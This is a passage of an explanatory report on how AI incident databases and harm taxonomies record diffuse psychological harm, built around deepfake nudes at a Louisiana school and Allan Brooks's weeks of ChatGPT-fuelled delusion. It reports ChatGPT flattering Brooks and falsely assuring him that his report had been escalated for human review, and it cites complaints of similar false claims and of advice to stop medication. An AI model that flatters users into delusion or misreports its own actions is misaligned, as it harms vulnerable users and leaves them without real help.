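# Recording diffuse psychological harm in AI incident reporting and evaluation

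## What diffuse psychological harm is and where it is recorded

Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental state or functioning, from passing distress and humiliation to diagnosable illness. Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to it, for example by producing a degrading image of someone or by agreeing for weeks with a user whose beliefs are drifting away from reality. Such harm is diffuse when it affects many people slightly, builds up over time, or has no single event as its cause. This is a working definition, because the field has no standard one.

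Incident reporting, an old practice in aviation and cybersecurity, means collecting accounts of what went wrong to keep it from happening again. Researchers began applying it to AI in the late 2010s, and legislators have since begun to write it into law. It suits car crashes, which have a time, a place and a damaged object, better than humiliation or delusion, which seldom have these features.

### Three cases

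On the morning of 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl went with two friends to the guidance counsellor of their middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Fake, AI-generated nude images of her friends were going round the school, and it turned out there were images of her too. The images spread on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after the recipient has viewed them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, no pupil owned up, and the principal doubted that the images existed. That afternoon, on the school bus, a boy was showing them to a friend, and the girl attacked him. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy…* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025), an Associated Press report, says that a disciplinary panel expelled her. At an alternative school she began skipping meals and for several days did none of her work, which nobody noticed at first, and her father got her into therapy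 for depression and anxiety. The sheriff's department eventually charged two boys.

Investigators found images of eight pupils and two adults, so at least ten people could be counted as victims. The humiliation can be roughly dated, but the depression came later and in a different place. The images surfaced only during an investigation that took weeks, whereas a camera filmed the fight and someone posted the video on Facebook. Sergio Alexander, who studies emerging technology at Texas Christian University, told the reporters that when adults ignore digital harm, "the only moment that becomes visible is when the victim finally breaks".

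In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that the episode began on 6 May and lasted three weeks. The chatbot told Brooks that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not graduated from high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and that ChatGPT was sentient, and he contacted government authorities in two countries to warn them. Nobody answered, which shook him, and then Google's chatbot Gemini told him that what he believed was impossible. In *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (Michigan Public, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Brooks describes suicidal thoughts, shame and embarrassment. He had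 no history of mental illness and is now in therapy.

Brooks is clearly the main victim in this case, though his family and the officials he contacted were also affected to some extent. The date of the harm is less clear. It could be the day he asked his first question about pi, the day he began to believe, or the day he stopped, since much of the distress he describes came with the discovery that none of it was real. The case is unusually well documented. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the conversation itself (Fortune, 2025), and Brooks told his story to *The New York Times*. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, and *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* (Mach, 2025) lists the alleged harms as financial, reputational and emotional. His suit became part of a consolidated proceeding in February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing him.

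When the public trusts recordings less, the harm has no single identifiable victim. After federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a Minneapolis resident, an AI-sharpened image made from real footage spread online. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, recounts how people used the altered image to discredit the authentic evidence. Because fakes exist, guilty people can dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. In an online experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that participants saw politicians who falsely called a scandalous video a deepfake as better leaders than politicians who apologised.

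People who dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made are not always believed. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments under a post by the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, who had claimed that a genuine recording of him was made with AI. Of these comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% accepted it. Commenters under a real deepfake of a Sudanese general mostly distrusted that too, but their stated reasons were more about who had posted it than about any sign of AI. Some of the distrust people now show towards recordings therefore predates the technology and would exist without it.

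When trust in recordings falls, everyone who may one day need others to believe a recording is slightly worse off, but the loss can't be dated. The evidence for it comes from surveys and experiments. heise online's *Studie* (2026), a German news item from October, reports on a study in which AI videos were massively undermining trust in moving images. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 participants, one group first watched AI-generated videos while a control group watched human-made ones, and then both groups watched human-made videos. According to its subtitle, realistic AI videos "disrupt confidence in authentic videos". Counting fakes is easier but doesn't measure this loss of trust. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything that the British charity Full Fact checks, and its *What's the harm?* (2026) follows that figure with the question of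 how many of them do any harm. Some loss of trust is also sensible when a video may well be fake, and it becomes harmful when people reject genuine videos.

### What "diffuse" means

Harm can be small for each person and yet widespread. A viewer who hesitates to believe genuine footage loses almost nothing, but a country may lose a good deal if many viewers do the same. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of recording such harm, which emerges across thousands of people and is "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Its example is YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed claims of election fraud disproportionately to the users most sceptical of the election. The editors recorded the case even though it is unclear whether any individual user was harmed.

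Harm can also accumulate, so Brooks may have been injured over three weeks even if no single reply injured him. Paeth and colleagues call the difficulty of dating such harm temporal ambiguity. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Nobody can establish exactly when the faulty component entered the process, and it is unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor must then choose between recording one long incident and recording a separate incident for every family.

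Some harms involve no discrete event. Examples are general doubt about whether recordings can be trusted, and a pupil's worry that a classmate could make a fake nude image of her, in a school where nobody has yet done so. Cumulative harms differ because they consist of events, such as messages, that someone with the log could list.

Even a grave injury to one person can be diffuse in the record, because the cases are scattered and each of them is private. James, a man in upstate New York whom NPR identifies only by his middle name, became convinced that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. His friends knew about an exciting project but not how deeply he was involved. He was still planning the rescue when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised himself, and until then nobody, including James, knew there was a case to report.

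After a relative spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily, Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, wrote to about 25 people who had posted similar stories on Reddit. About ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations. The support group that grew out of this, the Human Line, has around 200 members. These accounts show that serious episodes were going unrecorded, but not how common such episodes are, because the people came forward themselves. In October 2025, Fortune still reported only "at least 17" known cases.

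Hospital records are another source. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. The low frequency is somewhat reassuring, but such a search finds only what clinicians wrote down and misses people like James, who told no one.

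### Tangible and intangible harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides AI harm into tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as an injury or lost money. Intangible harm cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. The $900 that James spent is tangible harm under these definitions, while the belief that made him spend it is intangible.

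The distinction is practical, because tangible harm is easier to detect and the data on it are more consistent and less noisy. Paeth and colleagues add that intangible harm often depends on social norms or cultural context, and that the people who label incidents bring their own experience to the judgement. These labellers often cannot tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only might have. The distinction therefore reflects the quality of the evidence rather than the gravity of the harm, though a reader of the cleaner data might conclude that tangible harms are more serious.

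CSET separately distinguishes between harm that has occurred, as in an "incident," and harm that may occur, as in a "hazard."

### Incidents and hazards

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, the standard of proof is low. "Near harm" covers events that avoided damage only by luck, such as the editors' example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database classes a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" as an "issue" instead. This is awkward for psychological harm, because it puts distress that nobody has noticed in the same category as distress that has not happened. Paeth and colleagues planned to align "issues" with the term "hazard", which they expected to prevail.

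"Hazard" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the full wording. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four groups of harm:

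- injury or harm to the health of a person or of groups;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is a hazard under this definition, but would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database.

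The OECD's definition of an incident is broader than the word suggests. It includes a "series of events", which fits Brooks's three weeks, and a "circumstance", which might even fit a general loss of trust in recordings, with "communities" as the injured party. But its list of harms does not name psychological harm, which has to be counted as harm to health or, in the case of the Louisiana images, perhaps as a violation of rights. Humiliation that never turns into illness is the hardest to count as harm to health.

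### The databases and the other instruments

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue meant to make repeat incidents less likely. Each entry is based on one or more published reports, usually from the news media. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports.

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to collect news articles, group those about the same event and label them. Its page on Brooks, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), lists the harm type as "Psychological" and classifies the case as an injury to health. The page is dated 8 August 2025, when *The New York Times* published his story, rather than a day in May. Its machine-written explanation lists institutionalisation among the consequences, which NPR's account of Brooks does not mention.

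The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human curators, who draw on public sources. It covers more than AI in the strict sense, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes it as including controversies as well as incidents.

Databases are only one of several instruments for recording harm. A harm needs a name before anyone can file it, and harm taxonomies provide the names. For example, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* contains a proposed report form (2026) with a checkbox for psychological harm, alongside physical, financial and reputational harm. The box can only be ticked for an incident, and databases record incidents. Severity scales then rank the recorded incidents, and reporting laws require companies to notify an authority of some of the most serious ones.

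Much psychological harm is never reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, conclude that some of it is "too diffuse, private or personal to be reported", and that finding it requires surveys of how common it is and data from the companies that run the systems. Companies can search conversation logs for signs of distress. Researchers can question chatbot users or follow them over time, and can measure humiliation and trust in people who would never think of themselves as part of an incident. Before releasing a new model, developers test it on the kinds of conversations that went wrong with an earlier one and score its replies.

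## How harm taxonomies classify psychological harm

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm types with definitions. Annotators use it to label incidents that editors have already entered in a database, and anyone can then count the incidents of each type. If the list has no entry for psychological harm, a case like the one in Louisiana still appears in the database, but a search by type of harm won't find the girl's depression.

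### A category dropped and restored

CSET created its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. Annotators could mark several types of harm "caused or nearly caused" by each incident. According to the totals in the database's *CSETv0*, they marked psychological harm in 18 incidents, about as many as harm to physical health and safety (17). They marked harm to social or political systems in 19 incidents, harm to civil liberties in 16 and financial harm in 12. For 44 of the 100 incidents, annotators could not tell whether harm had happened or had only nearly happened.

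Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, presented the successor. They first set out a general framework, in which psychological harm and loss of trust are both examples of intangible harm. From it they derived a taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, and this records only three intangible harms "of special interest":

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech;
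- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race;
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that psychological harm is relevant to AI and say that future editions may include it. They say they chose harms that occur relatively often in the database, interest the wider AI and policy community, and are fairly easy for annotators to assess with sufficient certainty. Frequency is unlikely to explain the omission, since annotators had found psychological harm slightly more often than harm to civil liberties in the 2021 sample. Ease of assessment is a better explanation, because an annotator can read a racist output in a news report but usually needs a person's own account to know whether they suffered.

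CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* of these annotations show that 43 incidents involved differential treatment by race and 11 by disability, but not how many left anyone distressed.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the data fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and found that neither had one for psychological harm. They propose adding a separate field and define psychological harm as damage to the mental health and well-being of an individual or a group. Their examples, anxiety during power cuts and distress over disrupted services, reflect their focus on infrastructure.

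Psychological harm returned as a category in the AI Incident Tracker, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that automatically labels the AI Incident Database. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* began with ten types of harm based on CSET's work and now has 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A large language model (LLM) reads the reports on each incident and rates each type of harm on a severity scale. Because the scale rates incidents one at a time, its makers say, it "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events". Their example is labour displacement, but a general loss of trust in recordings builds up in the same way. Brooks's three weeks are easier to include because journalists had already gathered them into one story.

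### CSET's four-part test

CSET's annotators must also decide whether an incident is an AI harm at all. The definition requires four elements: actual harm (a "harm event") or potential harm (a "harm issue"), an entity that experienced it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently. The AI need not have malfunctioned or been the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as AI harm, although the train used AI.

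The Louisiana images pass the test because the people in them are identifiable, the girl's distress occurred, and the images would not exist without an AI system. Hoffmann and Frase give deepfake pornography as an example of AI harm that results in reputational damage and psychological harm. But their taxonomy has no label for psychological harm, so an annotator would probably file the case under detrimental content, which describes the images rather than their effect on the girl.

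The fight on the bus would be easier to classify. CSET counts any physical injury as tangible harm, even scraped skin. If the boy was scratched, an annotator could record a tangible harm to him, since the fight would not have happened without the images. (One could object that the girl's decision to attack him breaks the causal chain.) If the annotator recorded it, the record might contain a precise entry for his injury but omit her depression.

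Brooks also counts as an identifiable entity, and ChatGPT as an AI system, but the direct link is harder to establish. His lack of any history of mental illness and the surviving conversation suggest that he would not have come to believe something similar without a chatbot, but nobody can repeat those three weeks without one to check. Paeth and colleagues say this uncertainty affects incidents in general, since a causal claim is always partly about what would have happened otherwise. It is a particular problem for psychological harm because other causes of distress are common and often private.

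A general loss of trust in recordings mostly fails to meet CSET's criteria for harm. CSET relaxes its requirement for the harmed entity when the harm is intangible. Those who suffer tangible harm must be specific and potentially identifiable, but for intangible harm annotators only need to be able to characterise the group, for instance by a shared experience. People who saw the altered image of Alex Pretti might qualify. But when Mubarak Ardol dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made, no AI system had produced anything. His excuse was possible because deepfakes exist, and that is difficult to describe as the behaviour of a particular system.

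### Where annotators disagree

In October 2020 a Scottish football club broadcast a match using an AI camera that was meant to follow the ball, but it kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the play. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show how annotators can disagree. Some might see an inconvenience or a disappointment, while others might say that the referee or the fans experienced emotional distress, which would count as harm. More facts might not settle the dispute, because the annotators also disagree about how much discomfort amounts to harm.

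CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm, and they identified death most consistently. Refining the definitions, examples and procedures reduced their disagreement but did not eliminate it. Even a visible reaction may not make intangible harm much easier to identify. An observer can see a child cry at a violent video but cannot see the harm itself, which could also occur in a child who does not cry.

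For tangible harm, CSET also separates near misses from other issues. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a near miss in which a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. Such distinctions are seldom possible for psychological harm. Unlike the pedestrian, a pupil who has not yet heard about a fake nude image of her may already be harmed, because her classmates may be treating her differently.

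CSET stopped separating events from issues when the harm is intangible. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line is inherently less clear for these harms, and that reports in the AI Incident Database often lack the detail needed to draw it. The change spared annotators much guesswork, but any count of intangible harms in the resulting data combines harms that occurred with harms that only might have.

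### Broader taxonomies

Most other taxonomies include psychological harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, compared nine, including their own, and CSET's was the only one without it. Theirs grew out of the AIAAIC repository and the work of more than 25 volunteers. It has nine types of harm, and the psychological type alone contains eleven specific harms:

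- addiction, and over-reliance on a technology;
- alienation or isolation, anxiety or depression, and trauma;
- coercion or manipulation, and radicalisation;
- dehumanisation or objectification, and harassment, abuse or intimidation;
- self-harm, and sexualisation.

Even so, the harms in the running cases fall under several types. Humiliation appears only as a possible cause of anxiety or depression, and loss of dignity comes under human rights and civil liberties. Loss of trust is split among three other types. "Loss of confidence/trust" is a reputational harm and concerns how others see a person or organisation. "Institutional trust loss" is political and economic, and losing trust in accurate information is part of "information degradation", a societal and cultural harm. Someone who counted only the psychological type would miss the harms listed under other types, though annotators may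 give an incident as many labels as they think fit.

Abercrombie and colleagues classify a harm as actual if the articles and reports explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. In the Louisiana case, the girl's depression counts as actual harm because the Associated Press reported it. Harm to anyone else in the images would be only potential if no journalist described their state of mind.

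Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, have no psychological type. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five themes:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing a social group;
- allocative harms, such as the loss of a job opportunity;
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some groups;
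- interpersonal harms, including privacy violations and technology-facilitated violence;
- societal harms, including damage to knowledge, culture and politics.

Distress and loss of dignity fall under "diminished health and well-being", an interpersonal harm. One example is a woman who kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and couldn't tell the app to stop. Humiliation accompanies technology-facilitated violence, which includes creating sexual images without consent. Alienation appears both as a representational harm and as what people feel when a voice assistant doesn't understand them.

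This taxonomy accommodates diffuse harm most easily, because societal harms "do not necessarily arise from a single incident". Shelby and colleagues also wrote it for a different purpose, to help developers anticipate harm. A developer can consider a potential loss of trust without having to specify when it occurred or count its victims.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, did count. They collected 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and labelled them with 41 harms in 12 categories. Two of them trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and then settled every disagreement by discussion. Three of their rules affect the result:

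- An incident gets at most two harm labels.
- If there are more than two harms, the coders keep the most severe, judged by the scale of the harmed party and the magnitude of the possible harm.
- If the report doesn't say whether harm occurred, the coders assume the worst case.

The coders applied the worst-case rule to a case in which a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the decision was wrong, so they assumed that it was and that the owner suffered significantly. The limit of two labels can instead leave psychological harm unrecorded. If criminals use a deepfake to extort money, coders may use both labels for the impersonation and the financial loss, and have none left for the victim's fear.

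*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a slide deck that Li and Bickersteth presented at the privacy engineering conference PEPR 2025, gives the number of labels in each category. The totals add up to 802 labels, of which 69, or about 9%, are psychological. The psychological labels include 46 for sexualisation, 12 for harassment, abuse or intimidation, 5 for emotional distress, 4 for coercion or manipulation, and 1 each for over-reliance and addiction.

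Most of the recorded psychological harm therefore involves sexual imagery. Li and colleagues say that the psychological cases involving malicious use were largely pornographic material made without the knowledge of the person shown. The figure of 5 for emotional distress counts only incidents where distress was itself one of the two labels. People shown in the pornographic material were presumably distressed too, so the figure doesn't cover every incident that distressed someone.

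Harm to chatbot users is nearly absent from the paper. Li and colleagues completed it in May 2025, the month Brooks asked his question about pi, which was too early to include the best-known cases. They also expected to miss such harm because both of their source databases define an incident as a single event. They write that cumulative harms such as psychological addiction and isolation may fall mainly on users and are unlikely to appear in incident data.

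### One event under six schemes

The table applies the published definitions to the three running cases. Annotators might well choose differently in places, particularly for Brooks.

| Scheme | Louisiana images | Brooks's three weeks | General loss of trust in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | Psychological harm | Psychological harm | Harm to social or political systems |
| CSET, 2023 | Detrimental content, perhaps a rights violation | Perhaps detrimental content | Probably fails the four-part test |
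| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Psychological harm; child sexual exploitation and abuse | Psychological harm, perhaps epistemic harm | Outside the scale, which rates single incidents |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Anxiety or depression, objectification, harassment; loss of dignity (human rights) | Over-reliance, anxiety or depression | Information degradation (societal) |
| Shelby and colleagues | Technology-facilitated violence (interpersonal) | Diminished health and well-being (interpersonal) | Information harms (societal) |
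| Li and colleagues | Sexualisation, plus at most one other harm | Over-reliance or emotional distress; perhaps false beliefs (informational) | Erosion of trust in public information (informational) |

Four of the six schemes would put the Louisiana images under a psychological heading, but none would put the loss of trust under one. Two datasets may therefore differ in how much "psychological harm" they record only because their headings differ. The same word can also have different meanings. Abercrombie and colleagues use "sexualisation" to mean sexual interest in a technology, such as a user's attraction to a chatbot. Li and colleagues started from that taxonomy, but their 46 sexualisation labels seem to refer mostly to people whom someone else has sexualised with AI.

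The categories for trust are similarly confusing. In the slides, "loss of confidence/trust" is a reputational harm with 58 labels. If it keeps the meaning Abercrombie and colleagues gave it, it concerns the standing of a particular person or organisation. Categories closer to public trust have far fewer labels, with 6 for trust in public information and 4 for trust in institutions.

### How well coders agree

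These labels are reliable to the extent that two people, or a person and an LLM, would assign the same ones. Percent agreement is a misleading measure of this when a label is rare. If two coders each find emotional distress in five of 499 incidents, but never in the same one, they still agree on 489 incidents, or 98%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two coders in the example would score about 0.

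Abercrombie and colleagues built a tool that calculates alpha for every incident. Between February and April 2024, their working group produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds and used the disagreements to improve the definitions. They expect the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves, but they don't report it. No one outside the working group had tested the taxonomy, so even a high average might have partly reflected months of shared discussion.

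Li and colleagues report no agreement coefficient either, only that the coders reached consensus on everything. Consensus gives each incident a label but doesn't show how often the coders initially disagreed. CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. This process must have caught mistakes, but the published descriptions give no rate of agreement for psychological harm or any other type of harm.

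According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, its LLM tool for coding incidents agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published. This is encouraging only if the experts agree well with each other, and CSET's experience suggests that they may not for intangible harm. A separate figure for psychological harm would be more useful than an average over 13 types of harm, since easy cases such as deaths could raise the average.

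### Narrow or broad categories

The case for narrow categories is that people can use them consistently. Hoffmann and Frase want different organisations to be able to combine their data, which works only if they use labels in much the same way. If annotators can't agree whether the referee was harmed, a rise in recorded psychological harm from one year to the next may only reflect a more sensitive annotator joining the team. Broad definitions make this problem worse. Abercrombie and colleagues define over-reliance as "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in a technology's accuracy or other qualities, with results that range from anxiety and introversion to complacency. This definition fits Brooks rather well, but it might also cover someone who trusts a satnav too much.

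Leaving psychological harm out of a taxonomy also causes errors, and these are harder to see. Analysts can recode or exclude a doubtful label, but to recover one that nobody assigned, they have to read all the incidents again. Readers of the totals may also take the missing category to mean that there was little psychological harm. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy directs attention to some issues over others. CSET's three special interests were defensible in 2023 as a research programme, but they are a poor basis for judging which harms AI causes most.

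A better approach is to keep the broad category and record how good the evidence is for each label. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database hosts, already does this for the technical causes of incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe how its annotators mark each finding as known or potential, copy the passage of the report that supports it and explain their reasoning. For psychological harm, a first-hand account or a doctor's diagnosis could count as known, and an annotator's guess about the referee's feelings as potential. People who need reliable data could then use only the known cases. This would take longer, and known cases would favour victims who talk to journalists or see a doctor, but readers could at least see what evidence the totals are based on.

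None of this would help much with cumulative harm that never becomes an incident. For such harm, Li and Bickersteth recommend longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

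## How incident databases collect and count cases

Most psychological harm probably never reaches a database where annotators could label it. Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. A case has to pass all of them:

- detection: the harm occurs and someone could notice it;
- attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure;
- recording: a record of the harm exists and survives;
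- disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it;
- capture: the database picks up the report;
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A case must pass all six filters to be recorded, so the share of cases recorded is the product of the six pass rates. The paper gives no rates, so the numbers here are invented. If half the cases reaching each filter pass it, the database records 0.5⁶ of all cases, or 1.6%. If 90% pass each time, it records 53%. A change in one filter's pass rate changes the total in proportion. If publicity made victims twice as likely to come forward, recorded cases would double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

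This calculation unrealistically assumes that all cases face the same odds. Suppose instead that half the cases are conspicuous and pass each filter 90% of the time, while the other half are private and pass each filter 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but the database now captures 27% of all cases instead of 1.6%. Virtually every captured case is conspicuous, because a private case has a one-in-a-million chance of passing every filter, so even a large database can contain almost no information about private harm.

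Real databases seem to have the same tendency. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they are likely to record a case if it is sudden, dramatic and plainly related to AI, and if the victim is vocal and speaks English. One example is an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Databases seldom record slow, subtle harm to people in poorer or more remote places. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern.

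### Shame and unnoticed harm

Shame mainly affects recording and disclosure. People may delete a humiliating image or conversation, or keep it and show it to nobody. If shame cut disclosure from 50% to 10% and the other five filters each still passed 50% of cases, the share of cases that reach the database would fall from 1.6% to 0.3%.

The Louisiana case reached the AI Incident Database as Incident 1315. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists it under 26 August 2025, the day of the fight. A national news agency probably would not have written about the images without the fight and the expulsion. Similar cases in which the victim tells no one and there is no fight are presumably missing from the database.

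Databases also miss cases that go undetected because the victims don't know they have been harmed, such as a user who mistakes a delusion for a discovery. If anyone notices, it is often a relative. Michigan Public reports that the Human Line's members include friends and family of affected people, so the size of the group is not a count of cases.

People often don't connect gradual harm to an AI system. For example, a doctor who sees a teenager who has become more withdrawn over several months may not think to ask about chatbots.

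A general loss of trust in recordings goes undetected, but databases can record events that may contribute to it. The altered images of Alex Pretti are Incident 1358 in the AI Incident Database. Atherton, who edits the database, writes that it covers synthetic media that blur the line between authentic and manipulated evidence "in ways that plausibly erode public trust", especially when institutions spread them. The database records the images and their circulation, but whether people trusted recordings less afterwards has to be inferred.

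### How Brooks tried to report his case

Once Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, his case had passed the first three filters. He knew about the harm, blamed the chatbot for it, and had a transcript of over a million words. He then tried to report the harm so that OpenAI could protect other users.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) quotes ChatGPT's replies after Brooks told it that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it told him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked about the status of his report, and it replied that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

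OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic flag existed, so none of its assurances were true. They were probably worse than having no way to report, because a user who believed them would have had no reason to try anything else. But Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI's support team.

He told the team that the experience had severely affected him psychologically, and offered the full transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screening message, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. He objected that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make things up and advised him to click the thumbs-down button under bad answers. He tried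 a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result.

Adler has some sympathy for the company, which gets an enormous number of questions and whose support staff mostly aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. But few users are likely to report harm as persistently or with as much evidence as Brooks did, and even his reports didn't visibly reach anyone who could act on them. His case entered the OECD monitor only after he went to a newspaper.

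### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Users in the United States can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Journalists have obtained some of these complaints through public records requests. The technology site Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT for its article *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* and received 93. Many concerned ordinary consumer problems, such as cancelling a subscription. The eight that Gizmodo printed date from February to July 2025 and deal with mental health or ChatGPT's alleged dangers.

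One complaint closely resembles Brooks's experience. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania spent three days in April 2025 writing with ChatGPT about long-term trauma. By this user's account, ChatGPT said that it had saved the work and was contacting human support every hour, then said that it had done neither. In another complaint, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication, and that she had found no phone number for OpenAI.

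The complaints are weak evidence about any single case, since the FTC removed identifying details and Gizmodo could not verify the complaints. Some are also hard to classify. A user in North Carolina alleges that OpenAI stole more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint", and ends by describing loneliness and asking for help. A clerk who classified this complaint by its allegation would file it under intellectual property, but the more plausible harm is the writer's state of mind. A complaint from Washington state is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT drafted part of it.

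Eight complaints is a small number compared with the roughly 700 million people who were using ChatGPT every week at the time. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, eight complaints would correspond to about 170 people affected. The reporting rate for psychological harm is probably much lower, because fraud victims have usually lost money and know it.

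The news site FedScoop later obtained documents that raised the total somewhat. Its *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints of every kind against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a database meant to guide law enforcement. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but it is unclear whether the mental health complaints played any part.

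People who complain to the FTC have disclosed their case to a public authority, but it usually still does not get recorded in an incident database. The databases draw mainly on news, and the complaints became news only because journalists requested them.

### How cases enter the databases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. The interests of a small group of readers therefore shape what the database contains. Human editors check whether each submission describes a discrete incident, and sometimes group related incidents under one title. Atherton counts 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026,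 one of which dated from 2020.

The OECD monitor receives clusters of articles from a news platform and uses LLMs to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The software uses a rolling four-day window, so it may treat two articles about one event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to inflate the counts, because reporters often return to a story months or years later. Brooks's case made news in August 2025 and again in November, and each round of coverage could produce a new entry.

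The two methods yield very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards. Some of that gap must come from wider coverage, since software can scan far more news than 123 people can, but some of it comes from duplication.

### How many incidents one episode makes

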